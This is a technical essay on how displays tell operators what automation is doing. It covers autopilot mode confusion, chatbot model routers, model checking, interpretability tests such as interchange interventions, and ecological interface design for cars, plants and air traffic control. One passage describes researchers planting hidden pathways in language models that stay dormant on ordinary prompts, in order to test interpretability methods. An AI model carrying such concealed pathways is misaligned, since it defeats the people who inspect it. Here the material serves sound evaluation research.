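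Asking the chatbot which model is active is a poor substitute for a label, particularly when the router chooses a model for each message. Suppose a user writes about a bereavement and the router sends that message to a GPT-5 model. The user then asks which model is active. This question is not emotional, so the router may send it to GPT-4o, which answers "GPT-4o". That is correct for the new message, but it misleads the user, who wanted to know which model had answered the earlier one.

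A better display would have the routing software label each reply with the model's name. Like a line in a coding agent's action log, the label would then come from the same decision that chose the model. There is a reasonable argument for a discreet label, because a person in distress might take a prominent notice as a judgement on what they had written. A small label that users can open would avoid this without leaving the wrong name in the menu.

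### Behaviour that changes without a mode

The comparison with aviation works well for routers and for driving software that switches on and off. In both, ordinary code chooses among a limited number of states, so a designer can list them, display the current one and announce each change. The MD-88 captain and the GPT-4o subscriber each made a selection that the system then dropped without making this clear.

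Pilots have some advantages over the users of these products. They train on a particular aircraft, have a manual for its modes, and usually fly with a colleague who can check their selections. Chatbot users have none of these, and the company can change the model overnight. But users can normally stop and think about an odd reply, while the Strasbourg crew had 45 seconds.

The comparison is weaker when a neural network's behaviour changes gradually. As fog degrades the camera images, a driving network may detect distant cars less often, then nearer ones, without its software changing mode. A designer who wants an alert has to choose a threshold, which creates a boundary the network itself doesn't have.

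Suppose a car's measure of camera quality falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.4 over 20 seconds as it enters fog, and the driver sees an alert when it reaches 0.5, after 16 seconds. If the network stops reliably detecting stationary cars at 0.7, it has already been unreliable for 8 seconds, during which a car travelling at 25 metres per second covers 200 metres. Moving the threshold to 0.7 would remove this delay but produce more alerts in light mist, when the road ahead is usually clear. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for the confidence threshold that triggers each alert and for the changes it has made to reduce false detections.

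A gauge that rises and falls with visibility, like the beating heart in the fog experiment, doesn't require a single threshold. But it would have shown nothing wrong when Alpamayo-1.5 ran into stopped vehicles, because the images were clear.

Chatbots can also change their behaviour without switching modes. In the TalkTuner example about flights to Hawaii, a label giving the model's name would have stayed correct when the answer changed.

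## Checking by formal methods whether a display says enough

Designers can find out that a mode display is ambiguous before it confuses a pilot. If a system has a limited number of states, a computer can work through all of them and check whether the operator could have predicted what each button press would do. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a method for this in work with NASA.

Degani and colleagues treat the machine and the operator's knowledge of it as two separate models:

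1. List the machine's states and the events that move it from one to another, including automatic changes.
2. Build a second model from the display and the manual. It may merge several events under one name and leave others out.
3. Group the machine's states by what the task requires the operator to tell apart.
4. Run both models together from the starting state, and record every combination of machine state and operator belief that can occur.
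5. Search those combinations for faults.

Heymann and Degani later distinguished three faults. In an error state, the operator believes the machine is in one mode when it is in another. In a blocking state, an action would change the machine's mode, but the operator's model doesn't include that change. In an augmenting state, the operator's model includes a change that the machine will not make.

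### A robot with five states

Suppose the warehouse robot has a Go button, a Stop button and a detector that stops it for people. Plastic strips hanging in a doorway can look like a person to the detector, so pressing Go while the robot is waiting for someone to move turns the detector off and lets the robot push through. The numbers in the last three columns are the states the robot moves to, and a dash means nothing changes.

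| State | Label on the screen | Go | Stop | Person steps in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Parked | Ready | 2 | – | – |
| 2. Driving, detector on | Driving | – | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Stopped by the operator | Paused | 2 | – | – |
| 4. Stopped for a person | Paused | 5 | 3 | – |
| 5. Driving, detector off | Driving | – | 3 | – |

According to the manual, Go starts the robot, Stop pauses it, and a driving robot always stops for people. The task requires the operator to know whether the robot is stopped, driving with its detector on, or driving with it off.

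The check starts with a parked robot and an operator who correctly believes it is parked. The operator presses Go, a person steps in front of the robot, and the operator presses Go again. The robot is now in state 5, but the screen shows "Driving" and the operator believes the detector is on. This is an error state. If the operator had paused the robot instead, the screen would have shown the same label, and pressing Go would have led safely to state 2.

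A designer might first give state 5 its own label, "Detector off", and run the check again. The check still fails, because pressing Go at "Paused" can lead to two different modes. The operator would learn which one only after the robot had started moving towards the person. The designer therefore changes the label of state 4 to "Person ahead" and explains in the manual what both buttons do there. In the next check, each press has one possible result in each labelled state, and the operator's model predicts it.

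The manual matters as much as the screen. If it left out that Go works at "Person ahead", state 4 would be a blocking state, and an operator might press Go expecting nothing to happen. If it wrongly stated that pressing Stop again parks a paused robot, state 3 would be an augmenting state.

### Finding the smallest adequate display

Giving every state its own label always passes the check, but a complicated autopilot would then have far too many labels. Heymann and Degani's later procedure finds the fewest labels that pass. It starts by grouping states as the task requires. If the same event leads from two states in one group to different groups, those two states need different labels. The procedure repeats this comparison until no more states need to be separated.

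For the robot, the starting groups are {1, 3, 4}, {2} and {5}. Pressing Go leads from states 1 and 3 to state 2, but from state 4 to state 5, so state 4 needs its own label. States 1 and 3 respond identically to everything, so they can share a label. The smallest adequate display has four labels, one fewer than the corrected screen has.

In an example by Degani and colleagues, a machine has three safe states, one dangerous state and three buttons. One button is always safe. The safety of the other two buttons depends only on whether the machine is still in its starting state. The display therefore needs to distinguish the starting state from the other two safe states, but not those two from each other.

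If some events cannot occur in some states, the designer may have to choose among several equally small displays. The result also depends on the task. A warehouse manager who needs to know whether a stopped robot has an unfinished job would want the display to distinguish "Ready" from "Paused", and would have to add that requirement to the task before running the procedure.

The method checks whether a display contains the information, but not whether a person will notice it. The A320 window at Strasbourg showed different text for the two descent modes, so it could have passed this check.

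### An altitude that no display showed

Degani and colleagues applied the method to the autopilot of a modern airliner. They worked out the autopilot's behaviour through extensive simulator flights and took the pilot's model from the manufacturer's training manuals, which merged seven of the autopilot's 12 relevant events into two. The pilot's task was to know at every moment whether the aircraft would level off at the selected altitude.

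The check found two situations in which the pilot could not know how the autopilot would respond. In one, the pilot selects a new altitude after the autopilot has begun to level off. The autopilot's response then depends on the altitude at which it began levelling off, which no display on the aircraft shows.

Suppose a climbing aircraft began to level off as it passed 26,300 feet and is now at 26,500. If the pilot selects 26,400 feet, the autopilot will capture that altitude, but if the pilot selects 26,200, the autopilot will not capture it and will climb without limit. According to the manuals, the autopilot would capture neither altitude, because both are below the aircraft.

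The researchers also found a pilot's report of a similar event. A crew climbing to 27,000 feet had passed 26,500 when a controller told them to descend to 24,000. The first officer selected 24,000 while the autopilot was levelling off, and the aircraft kept climbing slowly to 28,500 before the crew noticed. The report is good evidence that pilots can miss the change of mode, but weaker evidence that the hidden altitude misled them, because 24,000 feet was well below the aircraft and the manuals also implied that the autopilot would not capture it.

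### The MD-88 altitude case

The MD-88 crew who climbed through 5,000 feet were flying a simulator in a NASA study of 22 airline crews. Rushby (2002) used their flight in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* to demonstrate a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach and prints the steps leading to any fault.

His model of the autopilot had four modes: climbing at a set vertical speed, climbing at a set airspeed, levelling off, and holding altitude. It also recorded whether altitude capture was armed. A third variable recorded whether the pilot expected the aircraft to stop at the selected altitude. Rushby required this to hold in every state:

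pilot expects capture = (capture is armed OR mode is levelling off)

The checker found a violation in 0.24 seconds. In the sequence it found, the pilot arms capture. As the aircraft nears the target altitude, the autopilot starts levelling off and disarms capture. The pilot then selects a vertical speed, which cancels the levelling-off. Nothing will stop the climb, but the pilot still expects the aircraft to level off. The captain in the simulator had made the same mistake.

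Leveson and Palmer had already analysed the case by hand and proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached the selected altitude. Their repair removed the original fault, but Rushby checked it and found another. If the pilot pressed the altitude-hold button during the climb, the repaired autopilot disarmed capture while the pilot still expected it. Rushby changed altitude hold so that it suspended capture instead of disarming it.

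The checker then found a third fault. If the pilot pressed the capture button again during the levelling-off, the pilot would expect capture to be off, but the aircraft would level off anyway. Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button at that stage. The three variables allow 16 combinations. The final version can reach seven of them, and the checker found no fault in those seven.

All of these repairs changed the autopilot, but Rushby also tested a display. He added a light that is on exactly when capture is armed, and a forgetful pilot whose expectation can flip at any moment. If this pilot reads the light before every action, his expectation is correct after every action. That assumption is demanding because in the simulator flight, the indicator for armed capture went blank only a tenth of a second before the captain turned the vertical speed wheel, so he had no time to read it.

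Rushby says he does not know whether his model matches the real autopilot. A rough model can be enough for finding faults, which was his aim, because an engineer can take any sequence the checker finds and try it on the real system. Finding no faults is less informative, because the real system may have states that the model leaves out. The model of the pilot is always a plausible guess, because no one can directly inspect a pilot's expectations.

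### Systems with no short list of states

The method still works for the ordinary code around a neural network. Engineers could use it to check the software that engages a driver-assistance system, or the router that selects which model answers a chatbot user.

The network itself has far too many states to check this way. Even if each of the 5,120 numbers in one layer of TalkTuner's chatbot could take only two values, the layer would have 2⁵¹²⁰ possible states for a single word, a number with more than 1,500 digits. Rushby describes checks of tens of millions of states as routine, and some methods handle vastly more, but not this many. The states also have no names, so a designer could not easily group them by what the operator needs to know.

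The nearest equivalent is causal abstraction, which tests whether a simple model with named variables correctly predicts how a network responds when someone changes its internal activity. A display can serve as the simple model. For the warehouse robot, that model has one variable, whether a person is ahead, and one rule, that the robot stops if one is.

The standard test is an interchange intervention, which uses activation patching. The researcher copies the activity that is supposed to carry the variable from a run on one input, called the source, into a run on another, called the base. The researcher then makes the same change in the simple model, setting its "person ahead" variable to the value from the source. If the network's action matches the simple model's prediction, the intervention counts as a success.

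Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, define interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) as the proportion of input pairs for which the two agree. For a display with one variable v, this is

IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[ L(bᵢ; v ← sᵢ) = H(bᵢ; v ← sᵢ) ]

L is the network, H is the simple model, and bᵢ and sᵢ are the base and source in the i-th of N exchanges. The arrow means that v takes its value from the source. The bracket equals 1 if the actions match and 0 if they don't.

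Suppose engineers copy the "person" activity into 100 scenes of an empty aisle, and the robot stops in 90 of them. They then copy the "no person" activity into 100 scenes with a person, and the robot drives on in 60. The robot does what the display predicts in 150 of the 200 scenes, so the IIA is 0.75.

The engineers could raise this score without improving the display. If they added 200 exchanges between scenes that both contained a person, the robot would probably stop every time, and the IIA would rise to 350/400, or 0.875. But the display predicts that the robot's action won't change in these exchanges, so they don't test whether the robot uses the displayed fact. A useful score would count only the exchanges in which the predicted action changes.

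It would also report the two directions separately. In ten of the empty aisles, the robot kept driving even though its internal activity now indicated a person, which is the dangerous kind of failure. In 40 of the scenes with a person, the robot still stopped after losing the displayed fact, perhaps because it held a second copy elsewhere.

The test should expose the fault in the robot whose brakes respond to high-visibility vests. If the engineers copied only the activity that the screen uses to show a person's shape, the brakes would not respond.

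Designers can also use interchange interventions to train an explanation. *CAuSE* (2025) describes a method for explaining image-and-text classifiers using a second network. The method makes matching exchanges in both networks and, during training, penalises differences between their outputs. A high score on the exchanges used in training would be weak evidence of faithfulness, so designers would need to test the explanation on new ones.

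### Where to find the variable

A network seldom stores a fact in one neuron, so the researcher has to find out which activity to exchange. A common method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a rotation R of the activity after which a few coordinates carry the variable. The exchange is then

new h = R⁻¹[ (I − D) R h_base + D R h_source ]

Here h is the activity, D selects the coordinates that carry the variable, and I − D selects the others. The researcher trains the rotation so that the exchanges produce the predicted actions, and leaves the network unchanged.

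This training introduces a weakness, because a sufficiently flexible mapping can produce the predicted actions by itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a mapping allowed to take any form can perfectly match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. The proof also assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different internal activity in the network.

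Their experiments went further than the proof by including networks that could not do the task, which was to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person in the story. When the mapping was flexible, untrained language models with random weights reached an IIA of 100 percent. These models had learned nothing about names, so a perfect score could not have shown how they chose one.

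With linear mappings such as the rotation above, only the fully trained model came close to a perfect score. A designer testing a display should therefore use a simple mapping and repeat the test on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy scores nearly as well, the designer can learn little about the display from the score.

### What an average score hides

Li and colleagues show how an intermediate score can mislead even when the mapping is simple. They trained a small language model to compute

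answer = (A and B) or C

where A, B and C are each true half the time. They then looked for activity that carried the answer. At one point in the network they found a candidate with an IIA of about 0.78, which might look like a good but noisy match.

The exchanges worked well among inputs where "A and B" was false, which is three quarters of all inputs, so the result was not simply noise. For those inputs, the answer equals C, so activity that tracked only C looked as if it carried the whole answer.

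Suppose a car should stop if the light is red and it is still behind the line, or if a pedestrian is ahead. A "will stop" indicator that showed only whether a pedestrian was ahead would be right most of the time, but wrong at red lights with nobody crossing.

To find such patterns, Li and colleagues tested inputs in pairs and looked for large sets in which, for at least 98 percent of pairs, transferring activity from either input to the other gave the predicted result. They then trained a classifier to recognise which set a new input belonged to. A display could use a similar classifier to warn the operator when the current situation is outside those in which the display passed the test.

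### Right answers by the wrong route

An exchange can also put the network into a state that no real input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose all of a network's normal states for some category, including (1, 0) and (0, 1), lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and so outside the circle.

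Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention, including a version of DAS, moved real networks away from their normal states. This shift is harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute, but it can also activate a pathway that the network never uses on ordinary inputs. The network then gives the predicted answer, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the exchanged activity normally controls that answer.

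Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily this happens by planting such pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so the models behaved as before, and the researchers could switch them off to see which successes depended on them. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", when the planted pathways produced unusual activity in individual neurons, 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes came mostly through those pathways. The search had been trained only to produce the right answer, which the planted pathways made easy.

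On the same task, two common measures of how far the exchanged activity lies from normal activity did worse than guessing at identifying the false successes. Liu and Chen's own test, which forces later neurons back into their normal range and checks whether the answer stays the same, worked better. But it was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

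The problem appears much rarer in models without planted pathways. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successes depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent did in one grammar test, but the researchers had barred the search from using the direction that normally carried the information. Interchange tests are therefore still useful, but a high score is better evidence if it survives a check of the later layers.

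### A proof about a model or a sample from a network

Model checking can prove that a display is adequate in every state of a given model. Interchange interventions test the real network, but only in the cases someone samples, so they produce an estimate.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, shows how to calculate the uncertainty. If the evaluator fixes the number of exchanges in advance and draws them at random, the number needed is at most

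n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the margin of error and δ is the accepted chance that the true value lies outside it. For a margin of 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, this gives 738 exchanges. The 200 exchanges with the warehouse robot give a margin of about 0.10, so the true IIA could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.85. An evaluator who keeps looking at the results and stops when they are good needs a different calculation. Asiaee provides one, along with a method that needed 10 to 30 times fewer exchanges in the experiments when the scores varied little.

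The result also depends on which exchanges the evaluator chooses. Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version that kept half the units in one layer. When each of those units had a 10 percent chance of being exchanged, the two networks agreed in 99.0 percent of cases. When the chance was 50 percent, they agreed in 68.9 percent. A display's IIA of 0.99 therefore means little unless the reader also knows how the evaluator chose the exchanges.

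Rare failures are the hardest to rule out by testing a sample. If 1,000 random exchanges all match the display's predictions, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Rushby's check of seven states was exhaustive, so it has no such sampling uncertainty, but its result applies to the real autopilot only if his model matches it.

Designers can sometimes combine the two methods. In the system by Jain and colleagues, a network lists facts about the road, and a fixed rule rejects any path that contradicts them. Engineers could reduce those facts to a few categories, such as red light or no red light, and check exhaustively whether the display tells the driver which fact the rule is acting on. They would still have to sample real scenes to find out how often the network gets the facts wrong.

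## Ecological interface design and showing the limits on safe action

Ecological interface design (EID) starts from the operator's work, whereas a model checker or an interchange test compares a display with the system behind it. Designers use EID to show operators the limits that the environment places on their actions, such as how hard a car must brake to stop before an obstacle. Operators can then see which actions are possible and which are safe.

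Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed ecological interface design around 1990 for power plants and similar systems. They objected to control rooms that gave each sensor its own dial and left operators to combine the readings. *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1990) describes what tying a shoe this way would be like. The operator types commands to two robot arms and watches 15 dials, which show three coordinates each for the two laces, the two arms and the shoe. If a lace snapped, the operator would have to work that out from the numbers.

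Ecological interface design aims to show directly the quantities that matter for the task. Someone looking for a seat needs to know whether an object can be sat on, not its height in centimetres. The psychologist James Gibson called such possibilities for action "affordances", and the word "ecological" comes from his theory of perception.

### Five levels of description and three kinds of behaviour

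The designer first describes the work at five levels, which together form the abstraction hierarchy:

- **Functional purpose:** what the system is for.
- **Abstract function:** the laws that govern it, such as the conservation of energy.
- **Generalised function:** the processes involved, such as heating or pumping.
- **Physical function:** the components and what each can do.
- **Physical form:** where the components are and what they look like.

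For each level of the hierarchy, the level above shows why something is needed and the level below shows how the system achieves it. For example, the plant needs heat to keep its water at the right temperature, and a heater supplies that heat. The hierarchy describes the plant rather than a procedure for running it. Mass and energy are conserved even when equipment breaks, so the hierarchy can still guide an operator through a fault for which nobody wrote a procedure.

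The designer then considers how people will use this information. Rasmussen distinguished three kinds of behaviour, and Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological interface design*, proposed a design principle for each. The principles are meant to support all three kinds without forcing operators to think harder than the task requires.

| Behaviour | Example from driving | Design principle |
|---|---|---|
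| Skill: practised movement, with little conscious thought | Easing off the accelerator as a gap closes | Let operators act directly on the display, and arrange it to match the way small movements combine into larger ones |
| Rule: a familiar cue triggers a known response | Braking when the brake lights ahead come on | Give each limit in the work its own consistent cue |
| Knowledge: reasoning about an unfamiliar problem | Working out why the car isn't slowing on a wet hill | Show the abstraction hierarchy, so that operators don't have to keep it in their heads |

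Operators can usually handle familiar events with skill and rules, which are fast. They need slow, effortful reasoning when something happens that neither they nor the designer expected.

### The braking needed to stop

Suppose a car under automatic control is approaching a stopped lorry in its lane.

| Level | For the approaching car |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Reach the destination without hitting anything |
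| Abstract function | The car must lose all its energy of motion before it runs out of road |
| Generalised function | Slowing down, or steering around the lorry |
| Physical function | Brakes, tyres and steering, and how much force each can produce |
| Physical form | The positions of the car, the lorry and the lane edges |

A screen that draws the lorry in its lane shows only the lowest level. The driver can see where the lorry is but has to judge whether the car can still stop. An ecological display would add the abstract function, which the designer can reduce to one number. A car travelling at speed v and braking steadily at a rate a covers a distance of v²/2a before it stops. Setting that equal to d, the free distance ahead, gives the braking needed:

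a_needed = v² / (2d)

In the earlier example, the car is travelling at 25 metres per second with the lorry 100 metres ahead, so it needs to brake at 25² / 200, or about 3.1 metres per second squared. The display could show this as a rising bar, with one mark for the hardest braking the automation will apply and another for the hardest the car can manage. The cruise control in an experiment described below could brake at up to 0.28 g, or about 2.7 metres per second squared. Hard braking by the driver on a dry road might reach 7 metres per second squared.

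| Distance to the lorry | Braking needed (m/s²) | Could this cruise control stop in time? | Could hard braking stop in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 2.1 | Yes | Yes |
| 114 m | 2.7 | Only just | Yes |
| 100 m | 3.1 | No | Yes |
| 60 m | 5.2 | No | Yes |
| 45 m | 6.9 | No | Only just |
| 30 m | 10.4 | No | No |

At this speed the car takes about 2.8 seconds to get from 114 metres to 45. If the driver needs one second to react, that leaves 1.8 seconds to decide to brake. An alarm that sounded when the cruise control reached its limit would come at the start of this short period. With a bar, the driver could have seen the need to brake growing well before then.

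The bar also shows whether the car is doing enough. Its rate of change follows from the formula:

change in a_needed per second = (v/d) × (a_needed − a_actual)

The bar stays still if the car brakes at exactly the rate needed and climbs if it brakes too gently. At 100 metres with no braking, the bar climbs at 0.78 metres per second squared each second, and the climb gets steeper. If the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the bar starts to fall.

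A driver can therefore judge the car's response without knowing what the car perceives, which mode it is in or why it is behaving that way. The bar climbs whether the car has failed to detect the lorry or has detected it and is not responding. In the closed-loop tests where gentle braking would have kept Alpamayo-1.5 from hitting a stationary vehicle, a correct bar would have shown that the car needed to brake modestly and was not braking enough.

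This remedy differs from making a display faithful. The bar doesn't show the system's beliefs or intentions, so it can't misrepresent them. But its information about the road can be wrong, and it doesn't show an engineer what to repair.

The formula also assumes that the vehicle ahead is stationary. If that vehicle is moving at a steady speed u, the designer has to use v − u in place of v, and if it is braking, the calculation needs its deceleration too. The bar doesn't account for the option of steering around the lorry. The mark for hard braking depends on grip, which a car can't easily measure until its tyres begin to slip. On packed snow the limit might be 3 metres per second squared instead of 7, and the car would then need about 104 metres to stop instead of 45. A driver relying on a mark fixed for dry roads could therefore think there was plenty of room to stop when there wasn't.

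Vicente and Rasmussen accept that their approach has this kind of weakness, and write that with such an instrument, "You have to trust the designer". The designer decides in advance which properties matter, and operators get no information about the rest.

### Experiments with simulated plants

Vicente and Rasmussen tried out their principles on DURESS, a simulated plant with two heated water tanks. The operator uses six valves, two pumps and two heaters to keep one tank at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C while supplying as much water as customers demand. A conventional display shows a diagram of the pipes with the setting of each component. Their ecological version adds the flows of water and energy.

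The display represents conservation of mass as a shape for each tank. The width of the top edge shows the inflow, the width of the bottom edge shows the outflow, and a line joins their ends. If the top is wider than the bottom, the line slopes like the side of a funnel, which shows that the tank is filling. If the line is vertical, the level should stay the same. When a valve blocks, its pointer still shows "open" because, like the lamp at Three Mile Island, it shows the command. The flow bar beside it drops to zero, so the operator can also see the result.

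The display can also help the operator find a fault. The temperature of a tank depends on the energy and volume of the water in it. If the temperature drifts, the operator can check whether a diagonal line representing the volume has moved. If it has, the fault involves the flow of water. If it hasn't, the operator can go straight to the energy flows to see whether the heater or the incoming water has changed.

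People generally did better with ecological displays. In two experiments with simulated plants of this kind, people using an ecological display reached their targets faster and kept the plant steadier than those using another display. In another study, which compared three ecological displays of a nuclear plant's cooling system, people detected faults best with the one that explicitly linked the plant's processes to the physical laws governing them.

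However, combining data can make faults slower to notice. When researchers varied how closely a display grouped related readings, people noticed sensor faults fastest with the least integrated version, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately with the most integrated one, although it contained no extra data. A single abnormal dial is evidently easy to spot, but diagnosing the fault requires seeing how the readings relate. A driver two seconds from a lorry mainly needs to notice that something is wrong, while an engineer studying the drive afterwards needs the diagnosis, so they may need different displays.

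### Showing drivers what cruise control can't do

Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, but only within limits that many drivers don't know. NHTSA reports that only two participants in a study of early buyers understood that their car's system did not detect stopped vehicles.

Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, tested a display of these limits with 24 drivers in a simulator. The cruise control kept the car 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead and could brake at up to 0.28 g. One group of drivers had a small screen on the dashboard, and the other had none. The screen showed a yellow shape whose position and size depended on three quantities:

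- **Time headway**, the distance divided by the driver's own speed, set the height of the shape on the screen. The shape sank as the gap shortened.
- **Time to collision**, the distance divided by the difference in speed, set how tall the shape was. It grew taller as a collision came closer.
- **The difference in speed** set how wide it was.

For example, a car travelling at 25 metres per second, 50 metres behind a car travelling at 20, has a headway of 2 seconds and a time to collision of 10 seconds. The shape was a triangle like a give-way sign when the driver was closing in or keeping pace, and a trapezoid when the vehicle ahead was pulling away. Dashed lines marked the point beyond which the cruise control could not brake hard enough. The researchers told drivers the braking limit and pointed out the shapes and lines, but did not explain what the lines meant.

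The vehicle ahead sometimes braked at 0.75 to 0.91 g, far harder than the cruise control could. Drivers without the display took longer to respond as these failures became more severe, while those with it responded faster and took about the same time in each failure. Drivers with the display also braked more often, kept a longer gap, and had no collisions, while the other group had five.

The collision count is weak evidence that the display helped. Even if the display made no difference, all five collisions would fall in the same group about one time in 16, and one driver could have had more than one of them. The faster braking and longer gaps are better evidence because they come from many more events. But when the researchers classified all 163 takeovers, in traffic and in rain, as safe or unsafe, the proportions did not differ significantly between the groups.

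The display did not seem to distract people. During the drives, they listened to descriptions of restaurants and answered questions about them. In the drives with rain, people with the display took 2.9 seconds on average to answer, compared with 4.1 seconds for people without it, and were no less accurate. Kunze and colleagues' heart display, by contrast, increased drivers' effort. The two experiments used different tasks, so they don't show which design is less demanding.

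Each drive with cruise control could include 44 failures in 20 minutes, and drivers who expect frequent failures watch more closely than ordinary drivers do. Seppelt and Lee suggest that the display might help more when failures are rare, because drivers would otherwise stop watching. That is plausible, but drivers might also stop looking at the display. The study compared the display with no display, so it does not show whether a simple alarm would have worked as well.

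A simpler design gives drivers similar information after the event. *Deceleration Meter for Enhancing Driver Situation Awareness and Understanding of Functional Limit* (Itoh, 2008) proposes a meter that shows the hardest braking of the last few seconds. After the cruise control has slowed the car sharply, the driver can see how close the system came to its braking limit. This could teach drivers what the system can do, but it would not help the first time a situation required more braking than the system could provide.

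### Faulty advice in air traffic control

An experiment at Delft University of Technology tested whether an ecological display helps people catch bad advice from automation. The 16 participants were students and staff who already knew the display. None was a professional controller, so the results apply to controllers only by analogy.

Controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally. When a participant selected an aircraft, a circular diagram showed every speed and heading available to it, and triangles covered the combinations that would bring it too close to another aircraft. An arrow showed the selected aircraft's current speed and heading. If the arrow's tip was inside a triangle, the aircraft was heading for a conflict, and any combination outside the triangles was safe.

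The radar screen showed positions measured by radar, while the triangles in the diagram used positions that each aircraft broadcast about itself. In the faulty scenarios, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its true one. This moved its triangle and made an area that led to a conflict look safe. As a result, three of the four pieces of advice in each faulty scenario were wrong. The software carried out its advice after 30 seconds unless the participant rejected it.

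Every participant could work out from a triangle's shape and direction which aircraft it belonged to. For half of them, clicking on a triangle also highlighted its aircraft and pointing at an aircraft highlighted its triangle.

In the more complex airspace, significantly more people with the explicit links identified the faulty aircraft and explained the error, but the difference was not significant in the simpler airspace. The result is encouraging but weak, because each group had only eight people and the researchers compared the groups on many other measures.

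A correct diagnosis did not reliably lead to a correct decision. Both groups accepted much of the faulty advice, and the links did not significantly change how much of it they rejected. Many participants had found that responding to the advice gave them manual control of the aircraft, so they clicked "accept" and then steered it themselves. This made acceptance a poor measure of whether they believed the advice. Some also misread the fault as a triangle of the wrong width, concluded that the advice was safe but inefficient, and made corrections that led to more work later.

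The explicit links also encouraged people to look for other solutions. An ecological display shows every safe action, so an operator may see several that look better than the one the automation recommends. This is useful when the advice is wrong, but the operator may also waste time overriding good advice. A company that wants staff to follow the advice may not welcome such a display.

People may also lose the benefits of an ecological display once it is removed. In *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control*, 16 students learned either with an ecological display or from instruction, and then all used a conventional radar screen. Overall, the two groups performed about equally well.

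### When a bad sensor produces a convincing picture

An ecological display relies more on calculation than a row of dials does. If one sensor is wrong, the software combines its reading with correct ones and draws a picture of a situation that doesn't exist. Operators may trust this picture more than a single strange number because everything in it fits together.

A small sensor error can make the braking bar misleading. If the sensor puts the lorry at 120 metres when it is at 100, the bar shows 2.6 metres per second squared instead of 3.1. That is just within the cruise control's limit of 2.7, so the car appears able to cope when it can't. An error in speed has a larger effect because the formula squares the speed. If the speed reading is 10 percent too low, the bar will be 19 percent too low.

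The experiments answer part of this objection. St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, gradually added noise to some of the sensors in a version of DURESS. People with the ecological display reached their targets significantly faster at every level of noise. But noise makes a reading fluctuate, which people can see and allow for, so it is easier to handle than a sensor that is consistently wrong.

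Another experiment compared an ecological display with a conventional pipe diagram, using either the fullest set of sensors or only the minimum adequate set. People diagnosed failures best with the ecological display and the full set. Because the display's advantage depended on the sensors, a plant that adopts the display but installs fewer sensors may not get the benefit. The researchers concluded that a display should give operators all the relevant information, particularly when a sensor may fail in a way nobody anticipated.

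A water tank shows why extra sensors help. Suppose 8 litres a second flow in and 5 flow out, so the level is rising, but the inflow sensor is stuck at 5. If the plant measures the level separately, the display will show equal flows beside a rising level, so something must be wrong. If the software instead calculates the level from the flows to save a sensor, the display will show a steady level while the tank overflows.

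Three sensors and one law can reveal the error but not locate it. The inflow reading could be too low, the outflow reading too high or the level gauge faulty. A second inflow sensor would help locate the error. Likewise, if the car's radar measures the closing speed directly, the software can compare it with how quickly the measured distance is shrinking. If the software calculates the closing speed from those same distances, the two will always agree.

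Independent data also made the fault visible in the Delft experiment, where participants could catch the false broadcast because the radar showed the aircraft somewhere else. But the mismatch was hard to see beyond about 50 nautical miles, because at that distance an error of this size barely changed the direction of the triangle.

In Seppelt and Lee's rain drives, the display had no data independent of the cruise control's sensors. Heavy rain made the cruise control lose the vehicle ahead for up to 5.3 seconds, and the car then sped up towards its set speed. The display's shape froze during these losses, when the driver most needed it. The designers had made the shape fade from yellow to grey in heavy rain to show that it was unreliable, but the fading made the freezing harder to notice.

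The display did not improve drivers' responses in these drives. This is weak evidence that it couldn't, because drivers mostly switched the cruise control off in the rain and braked in response to failures only 46 times. They could see the rain, so they didn't need the display to know they should be careful.

### When the same network drives the car and draws the limit

In a car with an end-to-end driving model, the simplest way to obtain the distance to the lorry is to read it from the driving network. The displayed limit then comes from the same network as the driving, so it doesn't give the driver an independent check. If the network fails to detect the lorry, the car doesn't brake, and the bar shows that no braking is needed.

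Basing a display on the driving network is less harmful when the network has the information but doesn't use it, because the display can still show it. In the simulated scenes where Alpamayo-1.5 planned paths into obstacles, a bar computed from readouts of its visual features would have warned the driver. But the readout trained on those scenes failed on reconstructed real ones, so the bar would have failed there too, with no visible sign. Such a display therefore can't be relied on to expose missing information.

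A designer can separate the limit from the driving network by computing it from a different sensor with simple code. How much this helps depends on how often the two systems fail together. Suppose each misses one stopped lorry in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both will miss the same lorry once in a million. If the separate system instead misses a tenth of the lorries that the network misses, both will fail about once in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. When the limit comes from the network itself, the limit and the driving will both be wrong once in 1,000.

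Two networks that use the same cameras can fail together in glare or fog. Two networks trained on the same recordings may both be poor at recognising an overturned lorry, even if they run on separate computers. A separate radar or lidar unit removes some of these shared causes of failure. Tesla's decision to rely on cameras alone makes an independent check harder, because any limit its cars display must come from the same images they use for driving. The driver can still check the display by looking at the road, and has a strong reason to brake if the bar is at zero while a lorry is visible through the windscreen.

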